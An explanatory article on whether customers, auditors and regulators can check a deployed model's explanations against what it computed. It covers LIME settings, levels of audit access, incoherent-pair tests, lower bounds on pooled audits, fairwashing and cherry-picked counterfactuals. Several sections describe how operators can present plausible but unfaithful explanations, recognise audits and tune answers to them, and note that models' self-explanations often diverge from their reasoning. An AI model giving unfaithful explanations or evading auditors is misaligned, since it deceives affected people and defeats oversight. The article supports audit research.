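# Can outsiders verify explanations of a deployed AI model against what it computed?

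## What has to be checked, and who can see it

Banks, employers, public bodies and AI companies use machine-learning models to make decisions or to advise the people who make them. Many also explain what their models do, and the organisation that runs the model (the operator) normally produces the explanation. An outside party is anyone who wants to check that explanation but does not control the model, such as a customer, an auditor, a researcher, a court or a regulator. How much an outside party can verify depends on what is in doubt and how much of the system the operator lets them see.

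Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan, a model scores her application, and the bank refuses it. The letter gives the reason as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a stock phrase from the sample refusal form that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) offers lenders in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on refusal notices, a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not tell her how or why a factor counted against her. She is therefore entitled to a true reason but receives nothing she can use to check it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that an applicant could use a revealing explanation to prove discrimination in court, so the bank would rather send one that nobody can contest.

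To believe the letter, she would need to know that the bank explained the same model that scored her (model identity), that it ran the explanation method with the method and settings it claims to have used (correct execution), and that the explanation describes what the model computed (faithfulness).

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Because a large model does not store a reason for each decision, the bank has to get one from a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account of the model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. In a note to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB warned lenders that they must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, and that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but that does not change the technical problem.

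An explanation can be checked for plausibility or for faithfulness, two properties that researchers often confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their simplest example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes a justification for each decision of some other model. The justifications may be convincing, but nothing connects them to how the other model made its decisions.

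Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their work does not test faithfulness either, which they show with a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their performance improves, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In lending, low income is one of the most plausible reasons for a refusal, so an applicant's or loan officer's acceptance of that explanation is not evidence that the model relied on income.

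Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it must disagree with the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for such a case will find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of inputs. Whether the bank used the same model and whether it followed its declared procedure are yes-or-no questions, but somebody has to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

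### How one answer can be right and the others wrong

The three questions are independent, and the loan case shows it.

Suppose the bank scores applicants with one model and keeps a second, tidier model for writing letters. It runs its declared method properly on the second model and gets an accurate description of that model. The explanation passes the checks for execution and faithfulness, but it describes a model that never scored the applicant.

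Suppose instead that the bank has a single model, and a clerk skips the explanation method and writes "income" because income is usually the reason. This time the guess is right. The letter is true and is about the correct model, but the bank did not follow its stated procedure, and the next letter may be false.

The bank may also use the right model and follow the declared method exactly, but the method is too simple to describe the model. Suppose the model penalises a low income only when the applicant has also changed jobs recently. A method that gives each factor a separate weight cannot represent that combination, so the income figure it reports will be inaccurate both for applicants who recently changed jobs and for those who did not.

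Yadav and colleagues similarly want proof that the bank uses one model for all customers, that the same model produces both the prediction and the explanation, and that the bank runs the explanation algorithm correctly. Their system provides cryptographic proofs of all three. They add that many of the problems they list persist even with a perfectly faithful explanation algorithm, because a dishonest operator can still swap the model or tamper with the run.

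### LIME, step by step

Much of the research on checking explanations deals with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME produces a local explanation, which is a simple model meant to match the real one near a single input. It needs nothing from the real model except its outputs. LIME works as follows for a loan application with numerical features.

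1. Generate many artificial applications near the real one by changing its features, and record the model's score for each.
2. Give each artificial application a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the real application and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance.
3. Fit a linear model to the scores, so that errors on heavily weighted applications cost more than errors on distant ones. A penalty or a cap on the number of features keeps the model sparse, which means that most coefficients are zero.
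4. Report the features with the largest coefficients as the reasons.

For text and images, the procedure switches words or image patches on and off instead of changing numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the real model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggest estimating how well the linear model fits the samples and showing that estimate to the user.

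An invented example shows how much the explanation can depend on σ. The applicant earns $40,000 a year and owes $20,000. The model gives her a score of 47, and the bank lends at 50 or above. Each extra $5,000 of income adds 2 points, at any income level. Repaying $5,000 of debt adds 4 points and owing $5,000 more subtracts 4, but larger changes in debt have no further effect. LIME normally draws its samples at random, often thousands of them, but eight fixed samples are enough here. Distance is measured in steps of $5,000.

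| Change from the real application | Score if lower / higher | Weight at σ = 1 | Weight at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income by $5,000 | 45 / 49 | 0.368 | 0.961 |
| Income by $15,000 | 41 / 53 | 0.0001 | 0.698 |
| Debt by $5,000 | 51 / 43 | 0.368 | 0.961 |
| Debt by $15,000 | 51 / 43 | 0.0001 | 0.698 |

Because the samples are symmetrical, each coefficient can be calculated separately if the sparsity penalty is left out. It equals the sum of weight × change × difference in score, divided by the sum of weight × change². The income coefficient is 2 points per step at any width because income's effect is linear. The debt coefficient at σ = 5 has a size of (4 × 0.961 + 12 × 0.698) / (0.961 + 9 × 0.698), or about 1.69 points per step. At σ = 1 the distant samples hardly count, and the same formula gives 3.99. A bank that reports only the leading reason would write "debt" at σ = 1 and "income"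 at σ = 5, and the reason would switch at a width of about 2.7.

Neither run involved cheating. Both used the same model, samples and formula, and the wide fit correctly shows that income moves the score more over large changes. But it is poor advice for this applicant, because repaying $5,000 would raise her score to 51 and get her the loan, while earning $5,000 more would leave her at 49. A published measure of fit would not have warned her, since the wide linear model still accounts for about 89 per cent of the weighted variation in the scores.

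The effect also occurs outside toy examples. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on a standard dataset of wines. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. At σ = 0.1 every coefficient was zero, because almost all the weight was on the wine being explained, which left too little information for the fit. A smaller width therefore does not necessarily give a more faithful explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed mathematically that when the real model is linear, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the model's true slopes, but that changing one parameter can make an important feature vanish from the explanation. A later analysis, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), treats a somewhat different set-up in which no choice of width cancels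 a coefficient. In that set-up, the problem came from the number of bins into which LIME sorts each feature. For one linear model with ten features, going from four bins to five pushed all the coefficients close to zero.

According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the kernel width on real data, so an outside party has no agreed correct value to hold the bank to. Declaring "default settings" doesn't settle the width either. Gaudel and colleagues give the default for tabular data as 0.75, while Garreau and von Luxburg give it as 0.75 times the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg also write the kernel with 2ν² where the original has σ², so the same number stands for a different width. A checkable declaration would have to specify the formula, the distance measure, the width, the bins, the number of samples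 and the random seed. Without these details, there is no definite standard for correct execution, and the bank can pick whichever honest run it prefers.

### Explanations of language models

Language models come with other kinds of explanation. The most familiar is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The rest draw on activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from activations, such as whether a user has revealed a political leaning. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes, which tests whether the model uses the information rather than merely containing it. An activation verbaliser is a second language model that describes the first one's activations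 in words. The same three questions apply to these explanations with little change. Someone reading a chain of thought may ask whether it came from the model that answered, whether the operator shortened or rewrote it, and whether the answer depended on it. On the last question, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported that models' explanations of their own decisions tended not to match their actual reasoning in the research it reviewed.

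### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues sort what an auditor may see into levels. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output or certain activations. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output responds to small changes), and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the model's surroundings, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. An auditor can have it with or without any of the others. The paper does not use the three questions, but its definitions imply roughly the following.

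| Access | Model identity | Correct execution | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can expose conflicting outputs; cannot tie an output to particular weights | Can repeat LIME, given all the settings | Can find counterexamples, one input at a time |
| Grey-box | Allows a finer comparison, for example of probabilities | Can also repeat methods that use the disclosed internals | Adds tests on the disclosed internals |
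| White-box | Can check that the supplied weights reproduce a recorded output | Can repeat any method, given all the settings | Can change the internals and watch the effect |
| Outside-the-box | Deployment records may name the version in use | Supplies the settings and code for a repeat run | Gives clues, such as flaws in the training data |

The refused applicant has less access than the first row of the table describes. She has one input, one output and one stated reason, and she cannot test what her score would have been with less debt. An auditor with black-box access could test that, and could rerun LIME with a few thousand queries. But the operator chooses what system answers those queries, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. They also note that a finite number of queries cannot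 guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

White-box access helps most with faithfulness. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who fears that a language model flatters its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can collect conversations and look for flattery. Access to the activations also lets the auditor train a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently in this way. Access to weights helps less with model identity. A file of weights that reproduces the applicant's score of 47 is consistent with the bank's account, but another model could also give 47, and the file does not show which model was running on the day she applied.

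Some arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a tutorial for the group's own software, describes one version, in which the auditor writes test code against a mock copy, and the owner reviews the code and runs it on the real system. This protects the owner's secrets, but without separate evidence of which model the code ran on, the auditor has to trust the owner's account.

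Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Documentation can provide information that the weights don't contain. For example, a deployment log may record which version scored which application and what settings the bank used to produce the letter, but the operator writes that log.

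## Mathematical results on checking explanations by queries alone

With black-box access, an outside party can collect a model's decisions and the explanations given for them and look for contradictions. Computer scientists have worked out how much this search can prove when the operator may be lying. That depends mostly on how many cases the outside party sees and how many people each explanation covers.

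### The bouncer problem

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a company that runs its model on its own servers to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but hides this by giving a reason they are likely to accept. The company's customers see only the model's decision and the explanation.

Le Merrer and Trédan divide the facts about a customer into two groups. Discriminatory features are the ones the operator does not want to mention, perhaps because the law forbids their use or because they are a business secret. All other features are legitimate. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "accept" and "refuse". Le Merrer and Trédan call a classifier C legitimate if changing the discriminatory features never changes its decision. This means that C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d′) for all x_l, x_d and x_d′, where x_l stands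 for a customer's legitimate features and x_d and x_d′ for any two values of the discriminatory ones.

They also require the operator to explain each decision with a rule whose condition guarantees it, such as "we refuse everyone who earns less than $45,000". A refused applicant who earns $40,000 can check that she meets the condition and that the decision follows the rule, but not whether the bank applies the same rule to everyone else.

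A dishonest operator can exploit this with what Le Merrer and Trédan call a public relations attack. The bank decides her case with its real, discriminatory model. It then builds another classifier that uses only legitimate features and gives her the same decision, and it explains that classifier instead. The explanation fails on model identity, as with the bank that kept a second model for writing its letters.

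A suitable substitute always exists. The simplest one refuses anyone with exactly her legitimate features and accepts everyone else. In fact, half of all legitimate classifiers would work, because each can be paired with the one that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one in each pair agrees with the bank's decision about her. With three yes-or-no features, for example, there are 8 possible kinds of customer and 2⁸ = 256 legitimate classifiers, of which 128 would refuse her. A customer can therefore never expose a false reason from one decision and one explanation, because an honest bank could have sent her the same letter.

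The attack is also easy to automate. In a revised version of the paper, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) give the example of a club that chooses whom to admit using a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The club admits disguised visitors only if they are under 60. To explain a decision, the attack deletes the age test from the tree and keeps the branch that the visitor's age led to. A disguised visitor of 62 hears "You cannot enter because we do not let in disguised people", while a disguised visitor of 49 hears that the club allows disguised people. Neither explanation mentions age, and each is consistent with the decision that visitor received.

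### Incoherent pairs

The two visitors can expose the club by comparing their cases. They form an incoherent pair, which is two inputs with the same legitimate features but different decisions. By definition, a legitimate classifier cannot produce such a pair. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that, conversely, every classifier that uses discriminatory features has at least one incoherent pair.

A single pair is therefore conclusive evidence that the model uses a discriminatory feature. Failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Proving that would require testing every possible input, which would take impractically long for a model with more than a few features.

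An incoherent pair refutes an explanation only if the explanation left out the discriminatory feature. Le Merrer and Trédan slightly overstate the case when they describe such a pair as proof of the attack, because a club that openly told people they were too old would produce the same pairs, and its explanations would be true. As they note, testers can find a pair without explanations, because it is defined only by inputs and decisions. The method is in effect the traditional test for discrimination, in which an association sends people who differ only in skin colour to the same door.

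It also shares the weaknesses of that test. The testers have to know which features the model uses. Le Merrer and Trédan cite an earlier study that counted up to 893 features in Facebook's system for placing advertisements. They also leave aside proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about forbidden ones. If a bank uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity and the testers class postcodes as legitimate, the testers will never find an incoherent pair.

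### How many pairs a tester needs

To see how hard the search is in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers with 24 features each. The networks classified customers as good or bad credit risks, averaging about 77 per cent accuracy. The researchers treated four features as discriminatory: employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner. For each of 50 customers, they replaced these features with those of each of the other 49, first one feature at a time and then all four together. That gave 2,450 tests per network, and each change in the predicted risk revealed an incoherent pair.

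Such changes were rare. If a test succeeds with probability p, the probability that n independent tests all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 1 per cent gives the number of pairs needed for 99 per cent confidence, n = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p). The last column of the table gives n for the measured rates.

| Feature changed | Tests that changed the label | Pairs stated for 99% confidence | Pairs by the formula |
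|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 245 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 106 |

The paper's numbers are all higher than the formula's. With all four features changed, the paper gives 160 pairs, while the formula gives about 106. The published numbers would be right for 99.9 per cent confidence if the entries for employment and age were swapped. The correction means a tester needs fewer pairs, but one applicant still cannot send a bank a hundred fake applications.

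Another limitation is that the confidence level applies to a model that changes its label at the average rate, but the 30 networks varied widely. For all four features, the average rate was 4.25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points. A network that changed its label in only 1 per cent of tests would require about 458 pairs. A tester who finds no discrimination can therefore rule it out only above a certain strength.

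These networks were ordinary credit models that had access to the four features and made some use of them; they were not built to discriminate. Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that stronger discrimination is easier to find. Let P be the share of the favoured group that the model accepts, and α the other group's acceptance rate divided by P. Suppose the model never accepts a member of the disfavoured group while refusing an otherwise identical member of the favoured group. A random pair of otherwise identical people then exposes the model with probability P(1 − α). Le Merrer and Trédan mention 0.8 as a common threshold for α, below which a regulator might suspect discrimination. At P = 50 per cent and α = 0.8, one pair in ten exposes the model on average, and about 44 pairs give 99 per cent confidence. With the same P and α = 0.1, eight pairs are enough. But if the model accepts only 5 per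 cent of the favoured group, α = 0.8 requires about 458 pairs, because most pairs consist of two refusals.

All these numbers assume that the operator answers testers as it answers everyone else, and does not limit queries or ban people who send too many. Setting the discriminatory features to random values exposed the German Credit networks more often, in 8.09 per cent of tests, but it produces odd-looking customer profiles that an operator could spot more easily.

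*XAudit* (2022) studies an auditor who receives correct explanations along with the decisions. In its experiments, every type of explanation substantially reduced the average number of queries, though the worst cases still required many. The paper leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so only an auditor who already has grounds to trust the operator can rely on this reduction.

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest two approaches. One is cryptography, which Yadav and colleagues later applied to explanations, although their system cannot stop a bank from training the model itself to produce innocuous explanations. The other is for customers to pool what they receive. Researchers had already used a similar method to study Uber's surge pricing with 43 accounts.

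### Pooling decisions and explanations

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many pooled cases an auditor would need. The auditor might be a regulator or a group of customers who have combined their letters. They treat a local explanation as a region R_x around the customer x, paired with a simple classifier g_x that is supposed to match the real model f inside that region. The clearest example is Anchors, a method that looks for a range of values within which the model nearly always gives the same decision. An anchor might be "we refuse applicants who earn less than $45,000 and owe more than $15,000". The region contains everyone who meets both conditions, and the simple classifier refuses them all.

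Four definitions measure how good such explanations are and how much they cover.

- The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom it gives the wrong decision: L(x) = Pr[g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R_x]. If the bank accepts a tenth of the applicants whom the anchor covers, the local loss is 0.1.
- The explainability loss is the share of customers whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, where the auditor chooses γ as the largest error to tolerate.
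- The local mass of an explanation is the share of the whole population that falls in its region.
- The locality λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation that the operator gives.

The tolerance γ is necessary because even an honest explanation may be wrong about some of the people it covers. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used explanations of positive decisions to predict the decisions in other cases. LIME's explanations had false-positive rates of 19.78, 15.71 and 3.33 per cent on three lending datasets, while the other methods compared had no false positives. So if a neighbour meets the condition in a customer's LIME explanation but gets a different decision, the bank has not necessarily lied. An auditor has to estimate how often such contradictions occur, which takes far more data than finding one.

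A small local loss is also not enough by itself to make an explanation useful. An operator could shrink each region until it contained only the customer, and the explanation would then be perfectly accurate but would not apply to anyone else.

In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework, the auditor must estimate the explainability loss from a random sample of n customers with their decisions and explanations. The framework allows an error of ε₁ in the threshold, as a proportion of γ, and of ε₂ in the final share. Unlike the testers who search for incoherent pairs, the auditor doesn't choose the customers. But the auditor does receive the exact region for every explanation, whereas a bank that sends out LIME's leading reason does not normally state where the linear model is supposed to hold.

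### Why small regions defeat the auditor

To judge an explanation, the auditor needs other customers from the region it covers, and one per region is not enough. Suppose that two banks divide their applicants into many small groups and give each group its own rule, and that the auditor accepts rules with fewer than 15 per cent exceptions. At the first bank, half of the rules have no exceptions and the other half have 20 per cent, so half are unacceptable. At the second bank, every rule has 10 per cent exceptions, so all of them are acceptable.

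An auditor who sees one applicant from each group will find exceptions 10 per cent of the time at either bank, so the auditor cannot tell the banks apart, no matter how many groups the sample covers. Seeing two applicants from the same group helps a little, because both will be exceptions 2 per cent of the time at the first bank and 1 per cent at the second.

To prove the lower bound, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg make this problem much worse by constructing two kinds of model whose exception rates match in their average and in the averages of their squares, cubes and higher powers. When both tolerances are 0.01, the sample gives the auditor no information about which kind of model it is until at least 24 customers come from the same region.

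The result is a theorem about every possible auditing procedure. For any procedure, and any locality λ that is small enough compared with the tolerances, there is a model and a set of Anchors-style explanations for which the auditor gets the wrong answer at least a third of the time, unless the sample is larger than

n = c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances. The proof uses c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1 and the amount of data grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The operator doesn't need an unusual population to make this happen. The theorem applies to almost any in which at least one feature varies continuously, as body weight does.

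Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that works when the regions are large. The auditor sets aside some of the customers and uses the rest to check their explanations. For each customer set aside, the auditor finds the others in the same region, counts how many of their decisions contradict the explanation, and skips the case if there are too few to judge. Apart from logarithmic factors, the procedure needs at most about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) customers. Like the lower bound, this grows in proportion to 1/λ, so auditing takes many customers when λ is small.

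If every rule covers at least 5 per cent of applicants, a random sample of 2,000 applicants will include at least about 100 people covered by each rule. A regulator could easily obtain 2,000 records. If a rule covers one applicant in a billion, the same check would require a sample of about 100 billion applicants.

### Regions in high dimensions

Accurate regions can be that small when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this for an artificial dataset of three nested spheres in d dimensions. A data point is equally likely to lie on any sphere. The model gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the opposite label to the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball around the data point and a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary through the ball.

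A flat boundary cannot separate the wide, curved pieces of the spheres inside a large ball. The pieces inside a small ball are nearly flat, but the ball covers very little of the data. By the theorem, the explanation for any point on the outer sphere must have either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d). In 20 dimensions, 3^(1−d) is 1 in 1,162,261,467. An auditor would expect to draw more than a billion random cases before one landed in the region, and a single case would provide little evidence about the explanation.

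One step of the proof in the appendix needs correcting. It uses 3^(1−d) as an upper bound on the fraction of a sphere covered by a cap extending 60 degrees from its centre, but the cited lemma gives this as a lower bound. The conclusion still appears to hold, because the spheres are so close together that a flat boundary would also fail on much smaller caps.

The closeness of the spheres is a reason to apply the result cautiously. In 20 dimensions, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than a millionth of the radius, and the gap between the middle and inner spheres is far smaller. Few real datasets would look like this. The example proves that accurate linear explanations can be confined to tiny regions, but it does not measure how large those regions are for any model in use.

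Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg support their claims about real methods with argument, without measurements. They note that researchers usually judge explanations of image classifiers by whether the highlighted pixels look sensible in that one image. A linear model built from those pixels would work on almost no other natural photograph, so its region probably contains almost none of them. They expect the same of LIME when it explains images. Anchors is designed to find large regions in tabular data, but for images it creates comparison cases by pasting parts of one picture onto others, which produces images unlike real photographs.

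### Where auditing remains possible

The lower bound is a worst-case result. For every auditor, some combination of model and explanations will be hard to check, but some operators' explanations may still be checkable. The bound also does not apply to Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features and underlie the popular method SHAP. A list of Shapley values does not define a region or a simple classifier, so there is no local loss to estimate. This leaves open whether outsiders can audit Shapley values by some other standard.

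Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can produce auditable explanations for tabular data with few features. Many loan decisions use such data. A bank may consider a few dozen facts about each applicant and give thousands of people the same reason for its decision. A regulator who collected these explanations could check whether people who met the stated condition got the stated decision.

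Passing this check would still not show that the bank gave the real reason. Suppose that nearly all the disguised visitors at the club are over 60. The rule "we do not let in disguised people" then has a very small local loss, even though the club is turning them away because of their age. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore regard a low loss as necessary for trust but not sufficient. The club would let in a disguised visitor of 49, which would show that its stated rule is false, so paired tests can catch a false reason that pooled records would miss.

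Some claims can be checked without a large sample. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly model-verifiable if running the model on a specific input determines whether it is true. Counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the decision, meet this definition. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt, an auditor can submit her application with that change and see whether the model approves it. This check does not depend on the size of a region or the number of dimensions, but it is only as reliable as the system that answers the query, and the bank may have chosen a true counterfactual to avoid disclosing an embarrassing one.

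In all other cases, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that a third-party auditor needs more access. They leave open what access would be enough. The obvious candidates are unlimited queries or a copy of the weights, since either would let an auditor run as many test cases as needed in even the smallest region.

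*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how many random examples it takes to estimate the average decision in the region around each person, which an auditor of Anchors-style explanations has to know. If every region is the entire population, a small sample is enough, however complicated the model is. But even for someone who knows the model completely, there may be no fixed number of examples that is enough for every possible population. This happens when there is no limit to how many people one can find who all lie outside one another's regions and whose regions each contain both decisions.

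Local loss depends on who the customers are as well as on the model. Suppose the bank's rule is wrong for applicants who have recently changed jobs. An auditor with the weights can discover that, but the rule's local loss could be 1 per cent or 50 per cent, depending on what share of applicants in the region have recently changed jobs. To measure the loss, the auditor needs records of the people who applied.

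## Experiments in which the operator chooses the explanation

LIME's kernel width is one of many choices that can change the reason a bank reports without breaking any method's rules. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that these choices let the operator pick whichever explanation suits it.

The argument depends on whether the people giving and receiving the explanation have the same interests. When a company builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most informative explanation. A bank and an applicant it has rejected have opposing interests, because the applicant may use the explanation against the bank.

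Bordt and colleagues find that the European rules on explanation, including the AI Act, then a draft, are meant to build trust and to help people contest a decision or do better next time. Both purposes require explanations to be true. People can reasonably trust a human expert's explanations over time, because an expert who misleads them loses their trust. A refused applicant may deal with the bank's model only once, so the bank has much less to lose.

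### How far the methods disagree

Bordt and colleagues used small public datasets to show how much freedom the operator has in choosing an explanation. They trained a gradient-boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict from 12 features in 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model was right in 87 per cent of test cases. They then explained one person's prediction with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals. One version of SHAP gave a large weight to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first.

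A single method can also give the operator many explanations to choose from. On a 20-feature version of the German Credit dataset, there were more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

The explanation also depends on which model the operator trains, even when the decisions hardly change. On data about diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations for a prediction they shared. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that changed a gradient-boosted tree's decision also changed the same decision by a simple linear classifier. On a breast-cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, which had 36 per cent accuracy.

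SHAP adds another choice, which is the reference population to compare each person with. In an artificial example with two groups, Bordt and colleagues explained the same decision using two reference populations. One feature received almost all the weight when they compared the person only with her own group, but the weight moved to the other feature when they compared her with everyone.

These experiments show that large disagreements occur, but not how often, because the charts cover only the first few people in each test set and the paper gives no overall rate. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. Bordt and colleagues reply that this is their point, since the bank decides what to measure.

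They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the operator's explanations and test the decisions directly. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could not determine which of two reasonable explanations is correct, but could detect tampering and absurd settings. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

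### Fairwashing

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reviews other researchers' earlier work on deliberate deception. Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that an operator could use explanations to make an unfair model look fair, which is known as fairwashing. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP could give innocent-looking explanations of a biased model.

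One proposed test for fairwashing covers explanations that are simpler models imitating the real one. The auditor measures how closely the simpler model matches the real model's decisions for each group of people. A large difference between groups may mean that the operator is hiding how the real model treats one of them. But every imperfect imitation shows some difference, so the test can raise suspicion but can't prove fairwashing.

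### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Hinns and colleagues studied a simpler deception, in which the operator generates several true counterfactuals and withholds the embarrassing ones. In their opening example, a lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. It would also have approved her if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so it should have given her the second explanation, which changes only her sex.

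Their definition of cherry-picking covers the whole procedure for producing explanations. The operator has a set of models, a set of methods for generating counterfactuals, and a criterion for ranking them, including a rule for ties. For each customer, the models and methods produce candidate counterfactuals. The operator cherry-picks if it reports any candidate other than the one its criterion ranks first.

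The operator can choose the criterion after seeing the candidate explanations. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The table shows three of her five candidates. The last column gives each candidate's distance from her real application after rescaling the features.

| She would have got the loan with | Features changed | Distance |
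|---|---|---|
| An income of €28,000, as a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| An income of €26,000, a permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| An income of €35,000, as a man, aged 32 | 3 | 1.470 |

If the bank's criterion is the fewest changes, it must report the first candidate, which reveals that gender mattered. If it says afterwards that its criterion was the shortest distance, it can report the second candidate instead. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor has no obvious reason to object. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance".

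They tested what an auditor could detect at three levels of access, using the same census data and DiCE's random search mode. The operator secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

At the highest level, the auditor had the code, the model, the stated criterion and the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The operator generated ten candidates per person. When the operator claimed to report the closest one, the auditor reran the procedure and found that the claim was sometimes false. When the operator claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, ties between candidates hid the deception, and the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. Checking the first 100 cases revealed eight violations. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the deception about 43 per cent of the time, and the auditor would need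 56 cases for a 99 per cent chance of catching it.

At the middle level, the auditor lacks something, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran the procedure with 50 different seeds for the model and 50 for the counterfactual search, with and without the secret restriction. This gave 100 pairs of runs, each run averaged over the same 500 people. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, so the dishonest explanations looked better. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and ruling out some features can steer it away from pointless changes. The counterfactuals' distance and apparent realism were similarly sensitive to the seed.

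These comparisons use only average quality scores. An auditor with the model and the method could instead count how often the explanations mention sex. If none of 500 reported counterfactuals mentions it but fresh runs often do, the auditor can easily see the restriction. The bank could still defend it by saying that applicants cannot act on advice to change their sex.

At the lowest level of access, the auditor has only the explanations, perhaps because customers have pooled the letters they received. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is then undetectable unless something limits the models and methods the operator might have used. A claim to use a simple model is one such limit. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear scorecard but tells some women that they needed a higher income and some men that they needed a lower one. A linear scorecard gives income one fixed weight, so it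 cannot produce both explanations, and the bank must have said something false.

Even a perfect re-run shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, not how many other runs the bank tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore want rules set before the operator generates anything, including seeds declared in advance, a fixed computing budget and a common criterion for each industry.

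### Auditors with private knowledge

If an auditor has only query access, the operator may also recognise the audit and change its answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up.

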